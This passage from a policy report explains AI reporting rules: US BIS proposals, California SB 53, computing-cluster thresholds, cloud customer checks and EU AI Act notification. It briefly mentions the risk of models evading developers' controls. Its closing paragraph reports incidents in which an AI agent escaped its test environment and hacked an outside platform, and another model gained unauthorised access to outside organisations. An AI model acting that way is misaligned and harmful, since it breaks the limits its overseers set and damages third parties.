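The Future of Life Institute wanted reports of unforeseen dangerous abilities within a week of discovery and a confidential channel for employees. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* proposed a voluntary channel for employees and third parties. METR suggested asking companies for internal surveys of how much faster their employees expected AI to improve over the next year.

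Each of these ideas has a sensible reason behind it. Departing employees can take secrets with them, and a company's forecasts could give the government an early warning. Yet the same reasoning would justify almost any question about an AI company, because nearly everything it does affects its abilities or its security. BIS might have rejected them all, but the rule would have let it adopt most of them just by adding questions.

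The industry groups admitted that flexibility has a use. SIIA expected current benchmarks to go out of date and wanted BIS to refine its questions about dangerous abilities over time. SIIA and CCIA also asked for "data minimization", meaning that BIS should collect only what it needs. SIIA argued that too much data could make the reports less useful to BIS.

### State summaries of risk from internal use

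California later adopted a narrower duty to report on risk in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The act covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, but the act does not require any developer to announce training runs. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

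Internal use matters because a company's employees may work with a powerful model for months before the public sees it. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), companies must also publish a safety framework covering this period, including the risk that a model evades the company's own controls. The reporting duty applies to "any assessment", so a company that had made none would have nothing to send and might be tempted not to test. The framework requirement partly addresses this because the company must publicly explain how it assesses the risk.

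Lawmakers had planned to make the internal assessments public. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, they removed that requirement and had companies send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services instead. LegiScan's *CA SB53* shows that the final law also exempts the summaries from public-records requests. The code, as published by Counsel Stack, allows officials to pass reports of safety incidents and reports from employees to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but that clause does not mention the confidential summaries.

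The duty took effect on 1 January 2026, but California has not said how many summaries it has received or what is in them. *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, Cal OES's filing page, gives no count. A developer following the default schedule of one summary every three months would have sent about four by the end of 2026. Some developers may have sent fewer, because they can choose another "reasonable schedule" if they inform the state in writing. The annual public reports required from 2027 will cover safety incidents rather than these summaries.

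New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, likewise requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

### Keeping a duty narrow

A government that wants only facts about compute can write a closed list of required information into the law: the developer's name and contact details, the expected dates and compute of the training run, and the location of the cluster. Officials who wanted anything else would have to amend the list in public. The Center for AI Policy supported BIS's proposal but asked the agency to state clearly what information it required.

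Closed lists suit compute better than safety tests, which change quickly. Under CCIA's proposal, BIS would write a standard questionnaire through open consultation and consult again before revising it. A law could fix the compute fields permanently and use this process for the tests. Even a fixed field needs care, because, as Omaar (2024) pointed out in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule*, "ownership and possession" of weights can be hard to establish for an open-source model with many informal contributors.

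Limits on how officials may use the information are harder to agree on. The law firm Skadden's note *US AI Industry Reporting for Duty* (2024) warned that BIS could use the information it collected to inform later export controls or other restrictions on foreign access to models. A company might report more candidly if the law allowed officials to use its answers only for industry studies and emergencies. But MIRI supported reporting partly because the information might help the government to "prevent or halt dangerous AI development". A strict limit would rule out that use, so the drafters would have to decide which purpose to serve.

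An expiry date would make lawmakers reconsider the duty after a few years. The companies intended their 2023 commitments to last only until regulations covered substantially the same issues, but the proposed rule had no end date. American law requires the White House budget office to renew its approval of government questionnaires at least every three years, but BIS planned to rely on its existing approval for industry surveys in general, so the renewal would not have been a separate decision about AI. An expiry date would be of little use unless the agency also told lawmakers how many reports it had received and what it had done with them.

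## Duties on owners and operators of large computing clusters

The 2023 order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" to report its existence, location and total computing power to the Commerce Department. The duty, as published in the Federal Register, covered companies, individuals and other organisations whether or not they developed AI themselves, so a company that built such a cluster and rented out every chip in it still had to report.

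### What counted as a large cluster

A cluster is a set of machines networked to work on one task. The order counted only clusters with fast networks, because chips that train a model together must constantly exchange updates to it. At 16 bits per parameter, one copy of a trillion-parameter model is 16 trillion bits, which would take 160 seconds to send over a single link of 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s). Training involves many thousands of exchanges, so real clusters spread the traffic over thousands of links. A warehouse of web servers with slow connections might do as much total arithmetic but still be useless for training a large model.

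California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a bill that the governor vetoed, later adapted the order's definition. So did BIS's proposed quarterly reporting rule, also published in the Federal Register.

| | 2023 order | SB 1047 | BIS proposal, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network speed | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Peak operations per second | 10^20 | At least 10^20 | More than 10^20, "without sparsity" |
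| Must all the machines be in one data centre? | Yes | No | No |
| Numerical precision | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

All three texts require the machines to be "transitively connected". If machine A is linked to machine B, and B is linked to C, all three machines belong to the same cluster even though A and C have no direct link.

Raising the network-speed threshold from 100 to 300 Gbit/s would have changed little. Common data-centre links run at 100, 200, 400 or 800 Gbit/s, so the change would have exempted only clusters with 200 Gbit/s links, which were typical of the older A100 chip. It would take about 320,000 A100s to reach 10^20 operations per second, and probably nobody had that many in one place. BIS didn't say whether it meant the speed of each cable or of each machine. A server with four 100 Gbit/s cables would exceed neither threshold if speed is measured per cable,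 but both if it is measured per machine.

Dropping the single-site condition mattered more. Suppose a company has 60,000 H100s in each of two data centres, joined by fast fibre. Under the order, each site would have a peak of about 6 × 10^19 operations per second, below the 10^20 threshold, so the company would have nothing to report. Under the proposal, the two sites would count as one cluster of about 1.2 × 10^20. The order's condition was out of date almost from the start, because Google had already trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres in 2023.

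The proposal still required fast links between the sites, but some training methods can work without them. In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers described one, called DiLoCo, in which groups of machines work separately and exchange updates only once every few hundred steps, and tested it on small models. If it works at the largest scale, a company could train one model at several sites whose connections are too slow for the sites to count as a cluster. BIS slightly widened this gap in coverage by raising the required speed.

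The order applied to anyone who possessed a cluster, while BIS's proposed rule applied to anyone "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession" of one. A company that had finished its cluster before the rule took effect could have argued that it had nothing to report, although BIS wrote in the rule's introduction that it expected reports from companies that "have developed" clusters. The rule also listed four topics for BIS's questions, all of them about models. None mentions a cluster's location or computing power, which the order had told Commerce to collect, so BIS would have had to request that information under its power to ask about other matters.

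### How many chips make 10^20

Nvidia gives the H100's peak speed as 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so a cluster needs about 101,000 H100s to reach the threshold of 10^20 operations per second. In 2024 xAI announced Colossus, a cluster in Memphis with 100,000 H100s, which is about 1% short of the threshold by this 16-bit measure.

With 8-bit numbers, Colossus had almost twice the required speed. Precision is the number of bits a chip uses to represent each number. With fewer bits, a chip can do more operations per second, but somewhat less accurately. Developers have gradually moved parts of training to lower precision. The table shows how many chips it would take to reach 10^20 operations per second, based on Nvidia's published figures for the H100 and for Rubin, its new 2026 chip.

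| Precision | H100: operations per second | H100s needed | Rubin: operations per second | Rubin chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 0.99 × 10^15 | 101,000 | 4 × 10^15 | 25,000 |
| 8-bit | 1.98 × 10^15 | 51,000 | 17.5 × 10^15 | 5,700 |
| 4-bit, for training | Not supported | – | 35 × 10^15 | 2,900 |

A company with 10,000 Rubin chips would be far below the threshold on the 16-bit figure but at more than three times the threshold on the 4-bit figure. The words "theoretical maximum" suggest using the highest figure, but "for training AI" suggests using the figure for whatever precision developers train in, which varies.

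BIS removed one ambiguity with the phrase "without sparsity." Sparsity lets Nvidia chips skip some multiplications by zero, and the company often advertises peak performance figures that are twice as high with it. The phrase ruled out these doubled figures. Developers seldom use sparsity to train large models.

American export controls on chips also offer a way to deal with precision. They multiply a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one. If the 10^20 threshold meant 16-bit operations, a company would need 25,000 Rubin chips to reach it based on their 16-bit speed, or about 11,400 based on their 8-bit or 4-bit speed. The number of chips would still vary with precision, but by a factor of about two rather than nine.

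The cluster threshold corresponds only loosely to the 10^26-operation threshold for models. A cluster at the threshold, with a peak of 10^20 operations per second, needs about 29 days to reach 10^26 operations at 40% utilisation. A cluster half that size takes 58 days, and one a quarter of the size takes 116 days, which is still within the two to four months that developers usually spend training a leading model. A developer could therefore train a reportable model on a cluster too small to report. Conversely, 2,900 Rubin chips that met the cluster threshold only on their 4-bit figure would need more than eight months to reach 10^26 operations in 16-bit training.

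### What a cluster report can show

A large cluster is much easier to observe than a training run. A hundred thousand H100s, with their servers and cooling, draw roughly 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. The owner needs a building, a grid connection or generators, a cooling system, and usually permits for all of them. Construction takes many months, and the site is fixed. A training run is a program on those machines that looks from outside much like any other heavy use of the same chips and leaves no trace on the building when it ends. Independent researchers already find large data centres from satellite images and permits, so a false report about a cluster would be more likely to be detected than one about a training run.

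The report also lets officials estimate the maximum number of models that developers could have trained at the reporting threshold. A cluster with a peak of 10^20 operations per second can perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations in a year at 40% utilisation, enough for a dozen training runs at the threshold. If a country's reported clusters add up to ten times that capacity, developers can't have used them to train more than about 120 such models in a year, though they may have trained others on smaller clusters.

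The three facts that the order asked for do not show what a cluster is used for. Its owner may be training one very large model, training a hundred small ones, answering chatbot questions or simulating the weather. The report also does not name the owner's customers, even though an AI developer may rent all its computing power and own no cluster.

Renting also makes it less clear who has to report. Suppose a cloud company owns the chips in a cluster and an AI developer has leased all of them for three years. The cloud company plainly possesses the cluster. The developer may possess it too, since it has exclusive use, but neither the order nor the proposed rule defined possession. Officials could count the cluster twice if both companies report it, or miss it if each leaves the reporting to the other.

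### Reports about foreign customers

The order told Commerce to fill part of this gap with reports from cloud companies. Three days after sending developers its first survey, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a draft rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The draft relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets presidents act against foreign threats in a declared emergency, so it concerned only foreign customers.

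A cloud company would first have had to determine which of its customers were foreign and verify their identities. It would have collected every customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and IP addresses. If a customer was a company, the check would have extended to anyone who controlled it or owned at least 25% of it, so a Chinese developer could not have avoided the check simply by setting up an American shell company.

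The cloud company would have had to report any deal that could let a foreign customer train a large model useful for malicious hacking. The report would have included the customer's details and the existence of the training run. The duty would have depended on what the company knew, but BIS defined knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, and a company could not have avoided the duty by choosing not to learn the facts. Knowing violations could have led to criminal penalties.

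Foreign resellers of American cloud capacity had to report the same facts to their American supplier, which would pass them on to the Commerce Department. The supplier had to cut off any reseller that refused.

Until Commerce wrote its own conditions, the order counted a model as potentially useful for hacking if training it took more than 10^26 operations and its developer used a cluster that met the definition above. Because both conditions had to be met, a customer could easily avoid the test by renting 50,000 H100s for two months instead of 100,000 for one. BIS planned to publish new conditions separately.

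Cloud companies would also have had to infer whether a customer's training run crossed the threshold, because they know how many chips a customer rents and for how long but don't normally see the computations. A customer renting 25,000 H100s for 120 days could perform at most about 2.6 × 10^26 operations, or about 10^26 at 40% utilisation. The bill would be the same if the customer used the chips to run a finished chatbot instead of training a model. A customer could also perform the first 8 × 10^25 operations of a training run with one cloud company and the last 4 × 10^25 with another, and neither would see a total above the threshold.

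BIS estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms, compared with at most 15 for its later proposal covering developers and cluster owners. The higher figure includes every telecommunications reseller in the country, though BIS thought the rule would not affect most of them. The rule covered so many firms because its identity checks applied to any company renting out basic computing, including through free trials. Perhaps a dozen of these firms could have hosted a training run of 10^26 operations. BIS estimated that each firm would spend $9,440 in staff time designing a system of checks, not counting the cost of operating it.

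The rule never took effect as drafted. In March 2025, AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) as not enacted. By then President Trump had revoked the order behind the AI reports. The identity checks were based on an earlier order, which Trump had signed on 19 January 2021, so they did not lose their legal basis in the same way.

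### California's customer checks

SB 1047 would have covered American customers as well as foreign ones. Whenever a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, the cluster's operator had to:

- record who the customer was, how it paid and its business purpose;
- assess whether it intended to train a covered model;
- repeat the checks before each later use on that scale;
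- keep the records for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request;
- be able to shut down promptly any resources the customer was using to train or run models.

The operator would have sent nothing to the state unless the attorney general asked. This would have kept the workload and the risk of leaks low, but officials would have had no advance warning and could have asked about a customer only if they already had a reason to be interested. The bill's last requirement, that operators be able to turn off a customer's machines, would have imposed a substantive safety duty rather than an information duty, and customers would have had to worry about interruptions.

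A customer was within scope if its resources "would be sufficient to train a covered model", but the bill set no time period. Even a few thousand chips are sufficient if the customer keeps them for several years. A drafter could avoid the problem by counting the operations available under one contract or in any 12-month period.

An operator would have faced fines of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, with a limit of $10 million for related violations. These fines were small compared with the rent a customer might pay to train a covered model. Such models cost more than $100 million in computing power, so the first fine would have been at most 0.05% of that rent. The attorney general could also have sought a court order, which operators would probably have feared more.

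After the veto, California's lawmakers dropped the idea. AGORA's summary of the law they passed a year later, State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists duties for developers and a plan for a public cluster, but no duties for private cluster operators.

### Clusters abroad

The American rules covered only part of the world's computing power. The proposed quarterly rule applied to the foreign branches of American companies but not to subsidiaries formed under foreign law, and the cloud rule expressly excluded foreign subsidiaries. An American cloud company could have had a Malaysian subsidiary run 100,000 chips and rent them to a Chinese developer without having to report the cluster or the customer under either rule.

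Export controls also give the government information, because exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to many countries and must say in their applications where the chips are going. In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing to most of the world and limited China's access to computing power in other countries. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) recounts that BIS announced it was ending the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply in full. By mid-2026 BIS was not enforcing the rule but had not formally rescinded it.

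The law restricted renting computing hardware less than selling it. In 2025 National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* concluded that once the Diffusion Rule was gone, no American export control would restrict the rental of cloud computing. But according to Kharon, a research firm, BIS said in a May 2025 policy statement that cloud services used to train models for Chinese companies might need a licence if the supplier knew of a link to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Ordinary commercial leases remained legal, and nobody had to report them.

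International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026) reported that the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill aimed at this kind of rental. On 16 November 2026, before the bill had become law, Commerce issued an interim rule that limits access from certain countries, according to Political Wire's *U.S. Moves to Limit Remote Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule applies to data centres around the world, according to Haslam's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* (2026).

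To follow these limits, cloud companies need much of the information that the abandoned cloud rule would have collected. A company can't refuse a customer from a restricted country until it knows who the customer is and who owns it. But the government learns only what the company must report or chooses to report. Two members of Congress introduced a bill called the Cloud Security Act in June 2026. IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes it as letting cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce. Because these reports would be based on suspicion rather than an amount of compute, they would give officials leads but no count of large foreign training runs.

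### Registers of clusters and electricity records

The United States has no general requirement to report large clusters, because the order was revoked and the quarterly rule was never finished. The most far-reaching proposal for such a requirement is MIRI's November 2025 draft international agreement to prevent the creation of superintelligence. Countries would have to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and keep it in a facility that inspectors could monitor. The order's limit was more than 6,000 times higher. The lower limit suits MIRI's aim of stopping large training runs, not just knowing about them, but it would cover many universities and small firms.

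Tom's Hardware reported that a draft US export rule in 2026 would have required foreign operators of very large clusters to invest in American AI infrastructure before they could buy AI chips. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft in March, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026), and an official called it preliminary.

Energy rules now also require some of the same information. Under the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment have had to report their location, owner, installed power and electricity consumption, among other things, every year since 2024. Five hundred kilowatts is enough to power a few hundred H100s. The reports cover two of the three facts required by the American order, existence and location, and officials can estimate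 the third, computing capacity, from the power figures.

The estimate is rough because newer chips perform several times as many operations for the same electricity. A site with 140 megawatts might hold 100,000 H100s, a smaller number of much faster chips, or a bank's ordinary servers. Also asking operators for the number and type of their AI chips would remove most of this uncertainty at almost no cost to them. However, the EU publishes only totals and collects the figures for energy policy, so the officials who supervise AI models would need permission to use the individual reports.

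In the United States, similar facts come out when companies seek permits and grid connections. *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, an order President Trump signed in July 2025, offers faster federal permits for data-centre projects above 100 megawatts. Officials may designate them "transparency projects", whose permit timetables appear on a public website, but projects that need no federal permit will not be listed. A 100-megawatt site could hold about 70,000 H100s, which is somewhat below the old cluster threshold, or enough newer chips to exceed it.

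Power requests also overstate how many clusters companies will build, because developers often apply in several places and build in one. A 2025 Texas law therefore requires anyone seeking a new connection of 75 megawatts or more to disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state. A register of planned clusters would need the same requirement to avoid counting some of them more than once.

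## The EU duty to notify the Commission

The EU's main notification duty covers AI models rather than the clusters that train them. Article 52 of the AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", a class that Article 51 creates for the most capable general models. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that ignore it.

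The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how officials interpret both articles. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

### Which models are in the class

A model enters the class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Measuring that directly would take agreed tests, so Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A model also enters the class if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact, whatever its compute. The Commission may consider, for example, how independently the model can act and what tools it can use.

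The presumption will match the definition behind it less closely over time. The Commission does not treat "the most advanced models" as a fixed level of ability, so the standard rises as models improve, but the compute threshold stays at 10^25 until the Commission amends it. A model slightly above the threshold may therefore be far from the most advanced, and its provider may argue in its notice that the model poses no systemic risk.

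The class covers only general-purpose models. The Commission's rough test for a general-purpose model is that it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that only plays chess or simulates the weather is outside the class, however much compute was used to train it. A model trained only on DNA sequences would probably be outside it too, whereas the American order of 2023 set a separate threshold for such models.

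The duty falls on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The provider can be based anywhere and can offer the model for free. DeepSeek, which the proposed American quarterly rule would not have covered, has to notify the Commission if it offers a large enough model in the EU.

The Commission treats in-house use of a model as placing it on the market if the use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. A developer that used a new model only to speed up its own research might argue that neither condition applied. It could then run a very capable model for months without having to notify the Commission.

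### What the notice contains, and when it is due

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, which shows the law as of July 2026, a provider must notify the Commission "without delay", and no later than two weeks after its model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met". The notice must include the information needed to show that the condition is met.

For a model over the compute threshold, the Commission asks for two things in particular:

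- the estimated training compute in FLOP, to two significant figures;
- a description of how the provider made the estimate, including any approximations.

Article 52 requires much less information than BIS wanted. The provider does not have to report test results, the location of the chips or how it protects the model's weights. It also does not have to wait for a reply before training or releasing the model.

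Providers file through EU SEND, a secure platform, rather than by e-mail, the method that American trade associations objected to. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, they must also use it to report serious incidents and, if they have signed the EU's Code of Practice, to submit their safety frameworks and reports on individual models. The Code is a voluntary set of measures that companies can follow to show they comply with the Act. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives compute figures and safety documents through one channel, although different provisions require them.

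### When a provider "knows"

The European Commission expects providers to estimate total training compute before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25 floating-point operations, the two-week notification period starts. If it is below, the provider must keep tracking actual and expected compute throughout training and any later development of the model, and must notify the Commission if the total rises above the threshold.

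Erben and colleagues put the moment of reasonable certainty at one to three weeks before a run. A provider that used its full two weeks to file would therefore notify the Commission between a week before training started and a week after. That is earlier than BIS could have counted on from quarterly notices.

The guidelines go slightly further than the Act. Article 52 refers to knowledge that the threshold *will* be met, while the Commission says a notice may be due once a provider can reasonably foresee that meeting it is "reasonably likely". A company that thought it had a 60% chance of crossing the threshold would probably owe a notice under the guidelines, but could argue from the text of the Act that it did not yet know it would cross.

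A provider can also delay the notice by deciding late. If it approves only the pre-training budget and leaves later refinement undecided, its honest estimate may be below 10^25. It would then have to notify the Commission when it approved the rest, perhaps months later. BIS did not define "plans", which would have allowed a similar delay.

### Counting the compute

Because the Commission wants the *cumulative* total, its rule avoids the American ambiguity about whether pre-training and training a model to reason are one run or two. The detailed rules cover several cases where developers might otherwise count differently:

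| Type of compute | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Generating artificial training text that is not public, including text the developer discards | Yes |
| Training the weights of existing models that the developer merges or builds on | Yes |
| Generating artificial text that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a larger "parent" model whose outputs teach this one | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during refinement | No |
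| Research experiments that only taught the staff something | No |
| Safety tests | No |

All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision. Providers count the operations their chips performed rather than measure the speed the chips could have reached, so they avoid the problem that made the American cluster threshold so uncertain.

The most important exemption is for parent models. Developers often use the outputs of a large parent model to train a smaller one, which is called distillation. The smaller model can be much more capable than its own training compute suggests. Its provider has to count the operations the parent used to generate private training text, but not the far larger number used to train the parent. The Commission can still designate the smaller model if it is capable enough.

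*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes a different count. Its first principle is to count all the compute a project used, which on its face would include failed experiments. But it would exclude the compute used to create existing open resources, whereas the Commission counts the training of any existing weights that a developer builds on. The paper also calls for itemised reports, which would let officials see how much of the total went into generating artificial text or refining the model. The EU notice gives them one number and a description of the method.

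The Commission allows a 30% margin of error, so a provider could estimate 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, when the true figure is 1.04 × 10^25, which is above it. The Commission relies on providers to keep monitoring the total and to document their assumptions, but it does not tell them to round up.

### Modified models and new versions

Companies market many refinements of older models as new models. The European Commission treats all versions that one provider derives from the same large pre-training run as one model. One notice can therefore cover several releases, and there will be fewer notices than product names. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a release needs a new notice, since companies seldom disclose which pre-training run it came from.

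A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model only if the change is significant. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold. For an original model classed as having systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

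The Commission chose a relative limit because the same amount of new training text takes more compute to process on a larger model. The limit gives odd results when the originals differ greatly in size:

- A company spends 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP modifying a model that took 5 × 10^25 to train. That is 30% of the original, so the company owes no notice, although its own work exceeded 10^25.
- Another company spends 4 × 10^24 FLOP modifying a model that took 1.1 × 10^25. That is 36%, so it becomes a provider and must notify the Commission.

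A model can also cross the threshold without anyone having to notify the Commission. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and releases it, and another adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, but the second company added 31% of the original compute, which is less than one-third. If the first company had done the extra training itself, it would have had to notify the Commission. The Commission calls this rule indicative, so it could still treat the second company as a provider. It expects few modifications to reach the one-third limit for now.

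### From plan to filing: a dated example

Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens and release it in the EU. One trillion of those tokens will be synthetic, chosen from five trillion that an older model of the same size will generate. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on one takes about six.

| Stage | Calculation | FLOP |
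|---|---|---|
| Generating the artificial text | 2 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^12 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| Pre-training | 6 × 10^11 × 1.4 × 10^13 | 8.4 × 10^24 |
| Later refinement | The developer's own budget | 2.0 × 10^24 |
| Total | | 1.14 × 10^25 |

The developer can check the largest item against its hardware. It has reserved 8,192 H100 chips for 30 days, each with a top speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, and expects to achieve 40% of that speed. Multiplying the number of chips, the number of seconds in 30 days, the top speed and 40% also gives 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

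On 1 March 2027 the developer settles the design and completes this estimate. It now knows that the model will cross the threshold, so it must file by 15 March. In its notice, it reports 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and describes the calculation. Pre-training runs from 22 March to 21 April and brings the total to 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold. Refinement begins on 26 April and lasts 50 days. If the developer uses compute at a steady rate, the total passes 10^25 FLOP on 11 May.

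The filing deadline is thus eight weeks before the model meets the condition. If the developer had been unable to foresee the refinement, it would have had until 25 May to file. The example also depends on the broad definition of training compute, because the developer would never have had to file under a rule that counted only pre-training.

### More than a reporting duty

The notice itself might take a few hours to prepare, because a developer needs the same figures to budget for the run. But it records that the model belongs to the systemic-risk class, and Article 55 imposes four substantive duties on the providers of such models. As the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes them, providers must:

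- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including tests in which people try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office;
- protect the model and the machines it runs on against theft and intrusion.

Providers of open-source models also lose exemptions that smaller open models enjoy, such as the one from keeping technical documentation for the authorities.

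In the dated example, the Commission would apply these duties from 11 May, when the model meets the condition. It also expects providers to assess risks throughout a model's lifecycle, which it considers to begin with pre-training, so a careful developer would start before then. If a provider argues that its model is harmless, the duties still apply while the Commission decides.

Unlike a company reporting under the American order, a developer that files a notice in the EU in effect admits that it must carry out a programme of testing and security, which gives it a reason not to file.

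Under the Act, a provider can gain from not notifying the Commission only if the omission goes undetected. The provider's duties depend on the model's training compute, not on whether it files a notice, so it must run the same tests either way. If the Commission finds out, it can designate the model as one with systemic risk, and the duties will have applied since the day the model met the condition. It can also fine the provider for failing to notify.

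The largest developers have little chance of avoiding the duty to notify. They sell their models to the public, outside researchers estimate the compute, and most have signed the Code of Practice, promising to run the tests anyway. A mid-sized company whose model is close to the threshold has more reason to try, because a serious programme of testing and security could add a lot to the roughly $7 million that such a run cost in chip time at 2024 prices.

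A company can legally avoid these duties by keeping its estimate below the threshold. The developer in the example could cut its training text from 14 trillion tokens to 11.5 trillion, which would lower its estimate to 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP. It would then owe neither the notice nor the four duties, although the model would probably be only slightly less capable. It could also distil a smaller model from a larger one, or choose the lower of two defensible estimates. No public evidence shows how often developers do any of this. The harm is probably limited, because the models involved are the least powerful in the class. But the Commission also loses information about them, which it might have kept if the threshold had triggered only a reporting duty.

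Lawmakers could reduce the problem by separating the two thresholds. If providers had to notify the Commission at, say, 3 × 10^24 FLOP and owed the heavier duties only at 10^25, notifying would no longer mean admitting that the heavier duties apply. Officials would also see which models fell just below the higher threshold, but they would have many more notices to read.

### Models that the Commission was not told about

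If a provider fails to notify the Commission of a model above the threshold, the Commission can designate the model itself, and the duties apply from the day the model met the condition. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The provider has done nothing wrong in that case, so the duties begin only when the Commission informs it. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

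Officials must learn that an undeclared model exists before they can designate it. They can see a released model, but usually not its training compute. A study for the Commission's research centre, in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, examines how difficult it is to verify declared and undeclared training runs. Employees can report violations through the AI Office's whistleblower tool, and companies that build products on someone else's model can complain through a separate channel. An employee who knows the real compute figure is probably the most likely source of a correction.

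### The first year

Article 52 took effect before the Commission could penalize providers for not complying with it. Providers that were already training or planning a model above the threshold on 2 August 2025 had until 16 August to notify the Commission. Providers with models already on the EU market have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act's rules for general-purpose models. This later deadline applies to most of the 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list. It can also apply to a version released today if the provider derived it from a model that was on the market before August 2025.

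In this first year, the Commission was lenient about the harder duties, promising to treat companies that had signed the Code but not yet fully implemented it as acting in good faith. It was stricter about notices, which it called straightforward and expected "without any further delay".

The European Commission has described in general terms what it gained. The AI Office "received information" and held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers to improve how they assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission calls these dialogues its first tool of choice and says it will continue or intensify them. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers before the EU authorities, found the supervision very cooperative. Neither account shows what a provider changed as a result, or whether officials learned anything from the notices that they could not have learned by asking.

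There appears to be no official figure for how many models providers have notified. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk, but none could be found as of early December 2026. The article sets no date for the first edition and lets the Commission protect trade secrets. Trade secrecy could justify leaving out an unannounced model still in training, but it is a weaker reason for leaving out models that anyone in the EU can already use.

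A company that modifies someone else's model could use the list to check whether the original is in the systemic-risk class, which it needs to know to apply the fallback limit of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Researchers could also compare the list with their own estimates and tell the AI Office about models that seemed to be missing, which would make it riskier for a provider not to file.

### Enforcement since August 2026

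On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced. The 2026 amendments to the Act postponed other parts of it but not this date. The Commission can now:

- formally request information;
- demand access to a model in order to evaluate it;
- require a provider to reduce a risk;
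- restrict a model's sale, or have it withdrawn or recalled;
- fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The maximum fine is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million, and €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. BIS could seek a fine of only $10,000 against a company that ignored its survey, though it could also seek a prison sentence.

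The AI Office used the first of these powers within weeks. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Officials wanted to see that providers had checked whether their models were in the systemic-risk class, had prepared their documents, and had either signed the Code or found another way to comply. Providers of systemic-risk models were also asked about their Article 55 duties. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, confirmed the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She said they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but did not name the companies.

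Two of them became known in October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, describes requests about two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office sent the requests after it found that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to the incidents. If the models were not yet on the EU market at the time, the answer may depend on how far the Act covers a developer's own tests.

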